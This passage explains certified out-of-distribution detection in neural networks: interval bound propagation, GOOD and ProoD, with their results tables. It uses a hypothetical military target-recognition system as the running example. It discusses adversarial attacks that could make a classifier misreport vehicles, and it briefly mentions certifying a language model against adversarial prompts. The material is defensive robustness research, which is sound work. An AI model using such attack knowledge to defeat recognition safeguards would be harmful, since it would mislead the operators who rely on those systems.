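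The ratio of the true range to the IBP range is what Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, call tightness. It is 0.5 in this example, and it would be 1 if IBP were exact. For a network of L layers without ReLUs, the two ranges are

$$\text{true: } \big|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{IBP: } \big|W^{(L)}\big|\cdots\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\varepsilon$$

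where the bars now mean that every entry of a matrix loses its minus sign.

Depth makes the problem worse because each layer starts from limits that are already too wide. If a network without ReLUs stacks copies of a layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂), tightness is 1 after one layer, 1/2 after two, 1/4 after four and 1/16 after eight. Mao and colleagues proved that tightness falls exponentially with depth in linear networks with random starting weights, and they found the same trend in ReLU networks. Width also reduces tightness, though less. A two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units starts with a tightness of about 0.056, so its IBP range is about 18 times as wide as the true range.

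Training can remove most of the excess. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network on its IBP limits adjusts the weights until the limits become tight. Mao and colleagues tested a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Training against attacks gave a tightness of 0.001, while training on IBP limits gave 0.803. But accuracy was 63.0% with IBP training and 81.2% without it. IBP is exact only if all the paths from an input to an output change that output in the same direction, which restricts the weights severely. In a two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 overall effects of inputs on outputs can have freely chosen signs.

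One kind of tighter calculation replaces each ReLU with a sloping line above it, which accounts for some of the shared inputs. In the two-input example, this lowers the limit on the logit difference from 0.8 to 0.6, and the certificate from 69.0% to 64.6%. Another kind splits the problem into cases according to which units are active. It finds the exact answer, 0.4, but the number of cases can double with every undecided unit.

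Surprisingly, networks trained on the loose IBP bounds have usually had better guarantees than networks trained on tighter ones. Mao and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier research that tighter bounds make the optimisation problem harder. IBP is also fast enough to run at every training step, since it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

### The GOOD training loss

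Confidence depends on the differences between logits, so GOOD bounds those differences instead of bounding each logit separately. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer lies between 0 and 0.2, the T-72 logit is three times that unit, and the T-62 logit is twice it. Separate bounds would limit the T-72 logit to at most 0.6 and the T-62 logit to at least 0, allowing a difference of up to 0.6. Subtracting the weights first makes the difference equal to the unit itself, which is at most 0.2.

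For classes k and l, with weight rows w and constants b in the last layer, the limit on the difference is

$$D_{kl} = \max(w_k - w_l,\,0)\cdot\overline{z} \;+\; \min(w_k - w_l,\,0)\cdot\underline{z} \;+\; b_k - b_l$$

where z̄ and z̲ are the IBP limits on the last hidden layer. The certificate follows from the softmax formula:

$$\text{confidence} \le \max_{k}\;\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(-D_{kl})}$$

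Ten vehicle types give 90 differences between distinct classes. If each difference has a limit of 0.97, the certificate is 22.7%, the figure for the chimpanzee photograph. If each limit is 3.58, the certificate is 80%, which leaves almost no margin for an operator who accepts inputs at 80%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues use this formula to compute certificates, but minimising it during training caused numerical problems. Early in training the limits are enormous, and on SVHN and CIFAR-10 they can be several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary classification loss. GOOD therefore takes the largest of the limits, a, and applies a damped loss to each training outlier:

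$$\log\Big(\frac{a^2}{2} + 1\Big)$$

For a = 1,000 the loss is only 13.1, so it does not dominate the classification loss, which is about 2.3 for uniform guessing among ten classes. For small a it is close to a²/2, so small improvements still reduce it late in training. The loss reaches zero when all the logits are provably equal throughout the ball. GOOD averages this loss over the outliers, multiplies the average by a weight κ, and adds the result to the usual loss on familiar images. This added term plays the same role in training as the second term of outlier exposure, but it covers the whole ball, not just the outlier at its centre.

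Even with damping, training is unstable if the full guarantee is required from the start. The classifier can collapse to uniform probabilities on every input, and it does not recover. Gowal and colleagues had already found that the radius in IBP training needs to start at zero and increase slowly. GOOD uses a similar schedule and also raises κ gradually. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, training started from a network that already had low confidence on unaltered outliers and ran for 900 more passes through the data. The radius reached its full value at pass 204 and κ at pass 298.

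### Outliers that resemble the trained classes

The training outliers for GOOD came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images and used 50 million of the rest, so the network typically saw each outlier only once. Some of the remaining images still showed objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and trucks. A network cannot have provably low confidence on a photograph of a dog labelled as an outlier and high confidence on a similar photograph labelled as a dog. If the loss enforces low confidence on the outlier, confidence also falls on the photographs labelled as dogs.

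The same would happen to a vehicle classifier if its supplier used an archive of unlabelled radar images as outliers and some of them showed T-72s.

A variant called quantile GOOD trains for low confidence at these difficult outliers but not in the ball around them. It ranks the 128 outliers in each training batch by their damped loss over the full ball, keeps that loss for a chosen share with the lowest values, and uses a radius of zero for the rest. GOOD-80 keeps the full loss for the easiest 80%, or 102 outliers, and uses the zero radius for the other 26. GOOD-100 applies the full loss to all of them.

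The ranking uses the network's own confidence bounds, so it cannot distinguish a mislabelled T-72 from a real eleventh vehicle that looks like a T-72, and both are likely to be in the spared group. The variant protects confidence on the trained classes by giving up guarantees for some of the outliers that matter most in target recognition.

### Results on digits and house numbers

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose a different radius for each set of familiar images: 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.03 for SVHN (house numbers), and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The table compares GOOD-100 with outlier exposure on MNIST and SVHN.

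| Familiar images and radius | Outliers | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC of outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Letters (EMNIST) | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% | 50.9% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 62.5% |

In the last two columns, GOOD's guaranteed AUC is above outlier exposure's adversarial AUC for clothing and photographs, so GOOD is provably more robust on those two, apart from sampling error.

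The results were best on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. GOOD-100 classified 96.3% of the images correctly, slightly more than the 95.5% of a normally trained network, and its guaranteed AUC was above 97% on all four of the main outlier sets. House numbers look quite unlike most web photographs, so the network can have low confidence on the photographs without losing confidence on the house numbers. For smooth noise, a set of blurred random patterns, the guaranteed AUC was only 73.5%. The team suggested that the house-number images may be similarly smooth.

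The letters are a better model of the eleventh vehicle, since they share many shapes with the digits. Although GOOD-100 had never seen a letter in training, its average confidence was 27.1% on unaltered letters, compared with 98.4% on digits. Outlier exposure averaged 87.9% on the same letters. GOOD-100's AUC of 99.0% was the best that Bitterwolf and colleagues knew of for this task. They noted that 100% is not a sensible target, because some letters, such as i and l, can be indistinguishable from digits.

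Almost none of this performance is guaranteed. The average certificate for a letter was 99.2%, close to the highest possible value, and the guaranteed AUC was 3.3%. The attacks brought the AUC down to 53.8%, little better than chance, so the true worst case lies between 3.3% and 53.8%. This is partly because the radius is large. A change of 0.3 can turn a black background dark grey and fade a white stroke by almost a third, partly redrawing the letter.

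The results on letters also show that people cannot reliably judge by eye which outliers will be hard for a network. GOOD-100 generally had low confidence on the letter o, which people often cannot tell from a zero, but surprisingly high confidence on y. A tester choosing vehicles for certification should therefore include some that look less like a T-72, as well as those that look most like one.

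### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

The next table shows GOOD's results on CIFAR-10 as it applies the full loss to more of the training outliers. The test outliers are from CIFAR-100, and the radius is 0.01.

| Network | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Average confidence, familiar images | Average certificate, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-0 | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
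| GOOD-60 | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| GOOD-80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| GOOD-90 | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| GOOD-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

Accuracy stays close to 90% in every row, so it doesn't reveal the trade-off between guaranteed and ordinary AUC. From GOOD-0 to GOOD-100, the guaranteed AUC rises by 54 points, while the ordinary AUC falls by 23. GOOD-100 separates unaltered outliers from familiar images less well than a normally trained network, which had an AUC of 84.3%. The last two columns show that certificates for outliers improve but confidence on familiar images falls, and AUC depends on the gap between confidence on familiar images and confidence on outliers.

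GOOD-80, the compromise that Bitterwolf and colleagues preferred, has a guaranteed AUC below 50%, the level of random guessing. The proof rules out a collapse like that of outlier exposure but does not show that the detector is useful against an attacker. GOOD-100's guaranteed AUC is only about four points above 50%.

The chimpanzee photograph's limit of 22.7% came from GOOD-80, whose average certificate on CIFAR-100 was 64.4%, so the photograph was an unusually favourable case. A single image can be misleading, so a supplier should report how the certificates are distributed over all the test outliers. The threshold also needs attention, because GOOD-80's average confidence on familiar images is only 64.1%. A threshold of 80% carried over from an ordinary classifier would probably send a large share of known vehicles to the analyst.

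A better proof technique would change little here. For GOOD-100, the adversarial and guaranteed AUCs are half a point apart, so tighter bounds than IBP's could raise the guaranteed AUC by at most that much. For GOOD-80, the gap is about six points. The gaps for the clothing and the letters are 18.5 and 50.5 points, which leave more room for improvement from a tighter calculation.

### Why accuracy suffers less than in certified classification

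IBP was first used to certify classification, by proving that a familiar image keeps its correct label throughout the ball. That guarantee reduces accuracy far more than bounding confidence around outliers does. In the comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 (about 0.008), while GOOD-80 had 90.1% at the slightly larger radius of 0.01. On SVHN, Gowal and colleagues' method had 85.2% at a radius of 0.01, and GOOD-80 had 96.3% at 0.03.

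The likely reason is that the two proofs require different things of the network. A certified classifier must keep one logit above all the others around every familiar image, including those close to another class, and IBP must be able to confirm it, so the function has to vary in the same places where it must be easy to bound. GOOD only needs the logits to be equal around outliers, which a constant function can achieve.

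IBP is also exact where the network's output is constant. If the upper limit of a hidden unit is below zero before ReLU, both limits become zero afterwards, and the unit passes on no uncertainty. Bitterwolf and colleagues noted that all the units in a layer may be off in this way around an outlier, which makes the output constant there. Around familiar images, the network can remain as steep and irregular as accurate classification requires, because GOOD provides no guarantees there.

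Certified classifiers have improved since 2020, narrowing the gap. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the main methods and compared them on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within that radius.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
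|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% | 55.5% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |

SABR applies IBP to a small box around a damaging point found by an attack, instead of to the whole ball. This makes the bounds used in training less pessimistic, and a separate verifier then produces the final proof. The deficit relative to GOOD-80 has shrunk from 19 points to about eight. The new figure may be slightly optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual in the field, and got worse results when they tuned on separate images.

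Methods have improved much less at larger radii. At 8/255, or about 0.03, the retuned versions of IBP and SABR both had a certified accuracy of about 35%, with clean accuracies of 53% to 55%. A buyer who also wants proofs for familiar vehicles can expect to lose substantial accuracy, even with current methods.

### What stops GOOD from scaling

GOOD needs a fairly shallow network, because the limits that IBP computes become too loose in a deep one. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 compares well with that of a certified classifier, and it equals the 90.1% of a normally trained network with the same architecture. However, Meinke and colleagues got 95.0% from a normally trained ResNet-18, a common deeper design. The guarantee therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, which a comparison between networks with the same architecture does not show.

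Making the network deeper would not necessarily help. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening the networks continued to help, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised its certified accuracy on test images from 55.9% to 56.2%. These networks were classifiers rather than outlier detectors, but the same calculation makes the bounds loose in both.

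Wider networks also need more memory. The GOOD network takes up 135 MB, and Meinke and colleagues noted that it needs more memory than a ResNet-50, which is much deeper and more accurate.

The number of classes is another obstacle. GOOD bounds the difference between every pair of logits, which makes 90 differences for ten classes, 9,900 for a hundred and 999,000 for a thousand. Its loss depends on the largest of them, so one badly bounded pair is enough to give an outlier a high loss. Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with the settings that had worked for CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed below 25%, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Better settings might have helped, but the result shows that the method does not transfer easily.

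A classifier of ten vehicle types would avoid the problem with the number of classes. The supplier would still need a shallow network that recognises vehicles well enough, and a large collection of radar images to replace the 50 million web images. All the GOOD experiments used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, while MSTAR images are often cropped to 128 by 128. Success with small photographs is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on radar images. A buyer should ask to see certificates from the actual system.

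### Later attempts to prove or test robustness around outliers

One way to avoid the restrictions on training is to train a network normally and use a stronger verifier afterwards. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) does this for networks with random elements, including dropout networks, which switch off units at random and average the results. Its verifier finds the worst case for each layer separately, with a penalty function for any mismatch between neighbouring layers. Every choice of penalty functions gives a valid upper limit on the confidence, so the verifier can search for the lowest limit and stop at any time with a correct proof.

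For a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 without regard to verification, this raised the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 from 0% to 29%. Berrada and colleagues also certified outliers under random noise whose exact distribution is unknown, where the guaranteed AUC rose from 5% to 23%. Such a guarantee could suit sensor noise better than one over a worst-case ball. Both figures are still well below 50%. Meinke and colleagues compared the verifier's results for networks trained on attacked outliers with those of GOOD and judged GOOD's guarantees to be significantly better, so a strong verifier does not replace training the network to be easy to verify.

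*VeriFlow* (2024) changes the set of inputs that the proof covers. It uses a flow model, a network that estimates how typical an image is of the training data, and a verifier that checks whether the classifier's confidence is low on inputs the flow model rates as atypical. This could cover outliers that no tester has collected, which balls around known outliers cannot do. But the proof's value depends on how well the flow model identifies atypical inputs. The choice of verifier also greatly affects the running time. At the smallest input size tested, ERAN, which propagates approximate limits, was about 50 times faster than Marabou, which searches for an exact answer.

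Other researchers have given up proofs and focused on withstanding attacks. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that certified defences, including GOOD, cannot compete with adversarially trained models at the common radius of 8/255. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) reported a further gain for adversarial training, with an average AUC under attack 7.07 points above the next best method.

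The GOOD experiments give some reason to doubt that certified training always loses at larger radii. At a radius of 0.01, the network trained on attacked outliers (ACET) had an adversarial AUC of 74.5% on CIFAR-100, well above any version of GOOD. At a radius of 0.03, close to 8/255, ACET fell to 34.5% while GOOD-90 still had 44.0%, of which 43.0% was guaranteed. Neither network had been trained for the larger radius, and a newer adversarial method trained for it would probably do better than ACET, though without a guarantee.

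## Certifying a separate detector to keep the classifier's accuracy

GOOD uses one network for two conflicting tasks. Telling ten classes apart accurately calls for a deep network, while getting useful limits from IBP calls for a shallow one. ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector), by Meinke and colleagues, uses two networks. An ordinary deep classifier predicts the class, and a small certified network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that the input is in-distribution. In the vehicle system, the classifier would choose among the ten types, and the discriminator would estimate how likely the image is to show one of them.

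### The combined confidence and its bound

Let q_y(x) be the classifier's softmax probability for class y, and let d(x) be the discriminator's probability that x is in-distribution. ProoD's final probability is

$$p(y\mid x) = d(x)\,q_y(x) + \big(1-d(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

This is CCU's weighted average with a neural network in place of the two Gaussian mixtures. The lower d(x) is, the closer every class's probability gets to 1/K. As in CCU, the order of the classes stays the same, so adding a discriminator to a trained classifier does not change its accuracy.

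The bound follows from assuming that an attacker can fool the classifier completely. No softmax probability exceeds 1, so the confidence is at most d(x) + (1 − d(x))/K. That expression rises with d(x), which means that its maximum over the ball B(z) around an outlier z depends only on the largest value of d in the ball:

$$\max_{z'\in B(z)} \text{confidence}(z') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{z'\in B(z)} d(z') + \frac{1}{K}$$

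With ten classes, the right-hand side is 0.9 times the largest d, plus 0.1. If IBP shows that d is at most 0.2 throughout the ball, the confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 28%. Even if the classifier labels an altered image of the eleventh vehicle a T-72 with full confidence, the combined system's confidence is still at most 28%.

The classifier can have any architecture, because the proof doesn't depend on its internal structure. The proof also needs only one bound per outlier, regardless of the number of classes, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes.

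The two networks compensate for each other's weaknesses. The classifier is trained with outlier exposure, so its output on an unaltered outlier is already close to uniform, even if the discriminator is wrong. If the classifier fails on an attacked outlier, as it may, the discriminator still limits the confidence of the combined prediction.

### Training the discriminator

The discriminator outputs a number g(x), which the logistic function turns into a probability, d(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). Its training loss is

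$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\log(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)})\big]$$

where ḡ(z) is the upper limit that IBP gives for g over the ball around the outlier z. Suppose an unaltered outlier has g = −3 but the limit for its ball is −1.39, which corresponds to d = 0.2. The loss uses the limit and comes to 0.22, whereas the unaltered image alone would give 0.05. Familiar images enter the loss unaltered, since ProoD makes no promise about altered ones.

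Training is much easier than for GOOD because there is only one limit to control. Meinke and colleagues still increased the radius and the weight of the outlier term gradually, but found training very stable, whereas GOOD's training sometimes fails. The discriminator has five layers and takes up 11 MB, less than a tenth of the GOOD network's size. Training it for CIFAR took about 16 hours on one graphics card.

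A larger discriminator would probably not give better guarantees. The team trained ten versions with different widths and five to eight layers, and found no relation between size and performance.

### Why ProoD needs a bias shift

The discriminator's loss gives familiar images and worst-case outliers equal weight, as if half of all inputs were outliers. As a result, the discriminator often gives familiar images a low d as well. This lowers their confidence towards 1/K, where it overlaps with that of the outliers.

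Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to g after training the discriminator, which multiplies the odds d/(1 − d) by e^Δ. For CIFAR-10 they used Δ = 3, a factor of about 20. The table applies that shift to four invented vehicle images. In the last row, d is the proved limit for the ball, and the classifier's confidence is assumed to be 100%.

| Image | d before the shift | Classifier's confidence | Final confidence, no shift | Final confidence, shift of 3 |
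|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh vehicle, unaltered | 0.70 | 20% | 17.0% | 19.8% |
| T-72 that the discriminator underrates | 0.05 | 99% | 14.5% | 55.7% |
| T-72 in a poor image | 0.60 | 85% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| Certificate for another unfamiliar vehicle | 0.20 | 100% | 28.0% | 85.1% |

Without the shift, the unaltered eleventh vehicle scores above the underrated T-72, although the classifier on its own distinguishes them easily. The shift corrects their order by giving the classifier's output more weight. But it also raises the certificate from 28.0% to 85.1%, above the score of the T-72 in the poor image, so that pair no longer counts toward the guaranteed AUC. An operator who accepts everything at or above 80% also no longer has proof that the altered vehicle will go to the analyst. To keep that proof after the shift, IBP would have to limit the original d to about 0.15.

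If the discriminator is perfect, a shift of 3 corresponds to familiar inputs being about 20 times as common as outliers, and a shift of 5 to about 150 times. Meinke and colleagues suggest choosing the shift, Δ, from the frequencies expected in a particular application. In target recognition, though, an opponent partly controls how often unfamiliar vehicles appear.

Without such frequencies, the team tried whole-number shifts from 0 to 6 and compared the results on images from the same source as the training outliers. Among the shifts whose ordinary AUC beat that of outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If none did, they chose the one with the highest ordinary AUC. This rule prioritizes performance on unaltered images. A user more worried about attacks could choose a smaller shift, but should expect worse detection of unaltered outliers.

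Δ must be chosen outside the training process. If it were learned, it would become large to raise confidence on in-distribution images, and ProoD would turn into ordinary outlier exposure with no guarantee.

### Semi-joint training

The team fixes the discriminator and the shift, then trains the classifier by applying the outlier exposure loss to the combined probability p(y|x) instead of the classifier's own output. The discriminator takes part in the calculation, but its weights stay frozen because changing them would undo the certified training. The team therefore calls this semi-joint training.

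Meinke and colleagues also tested skipping semi-joint training and attaching a discriminator to a classifier already trained with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, this version had a guaranteed AUC of 44.7%, compared with 46.1% for semi-joint training. The difference was larger on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs of nine kinds of animal, where the guaranteed AUC against flowers was 50.1% instead of 57.5%. The certificates depend only on the discriminator and the shift, so semi-joint training must do better by raising confidence on in-distribution images.

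A separate detector adds some protection to a vehicle classifier already in service without retraining the classifier or changing any of its labels.

### Low confidence far from the data

ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs far from the training data, which comes from requiring all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The units feeding that layer are ReLUs, so their outputs are never below zero, and an increase in any of them can only lower g.

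As in any ReLU network, when an image x is scaled by a growing factor t, every unit eventually changes linearly with t. Units can't go below zero, so none can keep falling as t grows, and each must be either constant or rising. If at least one is rising, its negative weight drives g towards minus infinity. Then d goes to 0, and the bound brings the confidence down to 1/K.

Suppose g = 4 − t along some ray. With ten classes, the confidence is at most 89.3% at t = 2, 55% at t = 4 and 11.6% at t = 8. Shifting the bias by 3 gives g = 7 − t, so the upper bound still falls to 11.6%, but at t = 11 instead of t = 8.

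The theorem fails on a ray along which every unit in that last hidden layer stays constant. Meinke and colleagues searched for such rays with 40,000 steps of gradient search for each of 100 directions, trying to keep g high at great distances. Even the highest d among the 100 directions fell to zero as the distance grew. They also followed random directions away from CIFAR-100 images and found that only ProoD and GOOD settled at uniform confidence, though GOOD has no proof that it always will.

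Unlike CCU's theorem, this theorem describes a limit and doesn't give a computable distance at which confidence becomes low. Real images also have bounded pixel values, so low confidence at extreme distances need not improve detection in practice, as Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. The team saw no harm from the negative weights, so the property has almost no drawback, but it gives little information about an eleventh tank.

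### Results on CIFAR-10

For the main comparison, Meinke and colleagues trained with outliers from OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs. GOOD had used 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew over offensive labels. GOOD therefore had to be retrained for a fair comparison, and its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 87%.

The radius is 0.01 throughout. Below the accuracy row, each table cell gives the ordinary, guaranteed and adversarial AUCs, in that order and in per cent.

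| Result | Outlier exposure | GOOD-80 | GOOD-100 | ProoD's discriminator alone | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 87.4% | 87.0% | none | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 outliers | 91.1 / 0 / 0.9 | 76.7 / 47.1 / 57.1 | 67.8 / 48.1 / 49.7 | 62.9 / 57.1 / 57.8 | 89.8 / 46.1 / 46.8 |
| SVHN outliers | 97.3 / 0 / 0.0 | 90.8 / 43.4 / 76.8 | 62.6 / 34.9 / 36.3 | 72.6 / 65.6 / 66.4 | 98.3 / 53.3 / 54.1 |
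| Classroom photographs | 100.0 / 0 / 2.7 | 97.4 / 70.6 / 93.6 | 84.9 / 74.6 / 75.6 | 78.1 / 71.5 / 72.3 | 100.0 / 58.3 / 59.7 |
| Smooth noise | 99.9 / 0 / 1.5 | 96.2 / 72.9 / 89.9 | 87.0 / 76.1 / 78.1 | 59.2 / 49.7 / 50.4 | 99.9 / 38.2 / 38.8 |

On unaltered images, ProoD performs about as well as outlier exposure in both accuracy and AUC. Under attack, outlier exposure's AUC falls below 3% on every set of outliers, while ProoD's provably stays above 38%. The results support the paper's title, which describes provable detection as "(almost) for free", at least for accuracy and ordinary AUC.

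The choice between ProoD and GOOD-80 depends on how the user weighs guarantees against accuracy and ordinary detection. GOOD-80 has much better guarantees for classrooms and smooth noise, a slightly better one for CIFAR-100 and a worse one for SVHN. However, its accuracy is 7.6 points lower, and its ordinary AUC for CIFAR-100 is much lower. Bitterwolf and colleagues' claim that certified detection is possible "without much loss in accuracy" is true of GOOD only in comparison with other shallow networks.

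GOOD's adversarial AUCs may also overstate its robustness. Meinke and colleagues' attack on the published GOOD-80 network reduced its AUC against CIFAR-100 to 63.9%, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had already reduced it to 48.2%. A stronger attack might also lower GOOD's figures in the table. ProoD's worst-case AUC is much less uncertain, since its guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by at most 1.4 points.

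### Results on CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet

The next table repeats the comparison for two other sets of familiar images, CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet. GOOD is missing because it could not be trained to a useful accuracy on CIFAR-100 and was not tried on Restricted ImageNet.

| Familiar images | Outliers | Outlier exposure | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 / 0 / 0.2 | 76.6 / 17.3 / 17.4 |
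| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.3 / 0 / 0.0 | 91.5 / 19.7 / 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0 / 0 / 0.7 | 100.0 / 22.5 / 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 99.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 98.9 / 9.0 / 9.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 / 0 / 0.2 | 96.9 / 57.5 / 58.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7 / 0 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 67.4 / 67.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 / 0 / 1.8 | 99.9 / 65.7 / 66.2 |
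| Restricted ImageNet | Smooth noise | 98.0 / 0 / 1.9 | 98.6 / 52.7 / 53.5 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.2% for ProoD and 77.3% for outlier exposure. On Restricted ImageNet it was 97.3% and 97.1%.

The guarantees on CIFAR-100 are poor largely because of the bias shift, which was 5. If d is proved to be at most 0.2 for an outlier before the shift, the bound on the outlier's confidence is 97.4% after it. The classifier gets nearly a quarter of familiar images wrong, so its confidence on a familiar image will often be below that bound, and each such image ranks below the outlier in the guaranteed AUC. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers, the selected shift was only 1, and the guaranteed AUC was between 23.1% and 33.9%.

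Restricted ImageNet gave the best results, and Meinke and colleagues believed these were the first worst-case guarantees of this kind on high-resolution images. This addresses one doubt about GOOD, which was tested only on images up to 32 by 32 pixels. But the training outliers were the ImageNet photographs that show none of the nine kinds of animal. ImageNet has classes for cars and airliners, so the discriminator had probably been trained on objects much like those in two of the three sets of test photographs. For a vehicle system, the equivalent would be to train the discriminator on radar images of many military vehicles beyond the ten. A supplier who has such images should use them, but leave some vehicle types out of training for the test.

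### Tight bounds, but close to chance

The first argument for ProoD is that its guaranteed AUC is well above zero on outlier sets not used in training. The guaranteed AUC also varied little across five training runs with the older outlier collection, averaging 42.2% against CIFAR-100 with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The guarantees partly hold at a radius of 8/255, about three times the one used in training. At that radius, the guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-10 was 39.2% for CIFAR-100 outliers, 46.9% for SVHN and 50.2% for classrooms.

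Yet many of the guarantees offer little assurance against an attacker, because they are close to or below the 50% AUC of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUC is 53.3% for SVHN outliers and 46.1% for CIFAR-100 outliers. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar set, the guarantees range from 9.0% to 22.5%.

The bounds are mostly tight, so a better verifier could do little to raise the guarantees. Attacks lowered the AUC against CIFAR-100 to 46.8%, and no verifier can guarantee more than that. The bounds are much looser for uniform noise, where the guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-10 is 35.0% and the adversarial AUC is 94.7%, probably because the classifier itself is hard to fool when the attack starts from noise.

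The discriminator is the weak part. Its ordinary AUC against CIFAR-100, measured without any attack, is only 62.9%, and its guaranteed AUC can never exceed that. Combining it with the classifier lowers the guaranteed AUC by another 11 points, from 57.1% to 46.1%. A buyer should therefore ask for the discriminator's own AUC on unfamiliar vehicles. If it cannot separate a T-62 from a T-72 in unaltered images, the certificate will not protect against altered images, however well the combined system performs in ordinary tests.

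Franco and colleagues re-evaluated ProoD on a wider mix of outliers and got somewhat higher averages. The published networks had a mean guaranteed AUC of 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 37.7% on CIFAR-100. Retraining on 50,000 OpenImages photographs gave 63.4% and 37.7%. The retraining table also contains an impossible result for ATOM, a detector trained on attacked outliers. Its guaranteed AUC (a lower bound) is 97.6%, which is higher than its adversarial AUC (an upper bound) of 62.8%, so the other retraining figures deserve some caution.

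### Stated limits

Meinke and colleagues list several limits of ProoD. It needs a suitable collection of training outliers. Its bound covers the L-infinity ball, and other threat models would require a proof method other than IBP. ProoD also doesn't protect familiar images by itself. On CIFAR-10, Franco and colleagues found that attacks changing each pixel by at most 2/255 cut its accuracy from 95.5% to 2.7%, and attacks of up to 8/255 cut it to zero. An opponent could therefore almost always cause a T-72 to be reported as a truck.

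Replacing the classifier with one trained to withstand attacks improves detection under attack but weakens the guarantee. Meinke and colleagues added their discriminator to such a classifier, which had an accuracy of 87.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 58.5% under attack at 8/255. When CIFAR-100 outliers were attacked at the usual radius of 0.01, the combination had an AUC of 75.6%, compared with 46.8% for standard ProoD. Most of this came from the robust classifier, which had an AUC of 75.3% without the discriminator. The guaranteed AUC, however, was 14.3%. Robust classifiers tend to be less confident about familiar images, which would explain the drop in the guarantee. The combination may well be better for a system that faces real attackers, but the reason to choose it would be its results under attack rather than its certificate.

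The most serious limit concerns FPR95, the share of outliers accepted at a standard threshold. ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 was 99.9% for CIFAR-100 outliers on CIFAR-10 and 100% in all the other main tests, so it guarantees almost nothing at that threshold. Meinke and colleagues concluded that no current method, including their own, could give non-trivial bounds on this rate. The discriminator alone did a little better, with 63.7% to 67.8% for the three sets of photographs on Restricted ImageNet, but it also accepted more than half of those outliers when they were unaltered. Franco and colleagues later reported an average of 72.5% for the published GOOD network. Operators work with a threshold rather than an AUC, so this limit matters more in practice than the tables above might suggest.

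### Work since 2025

Recent work has mostly developed other kinds of guarantee instead of strengthening ProoD's. The guarantee closest in structure to ProoD's comes from *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), which uses a second, weaker language model to certify that a model will keep to its intended subject under adversarial prompts. The weaker model needs only limited language skills, much as ProoD's discriminator does not need to classify.

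*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPADE, a statistical method that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest training images of each class. SPADE fits a distribution to the largest such distances within the class, and the classifier abstains when a new image's distance exceeds nearly all of them.

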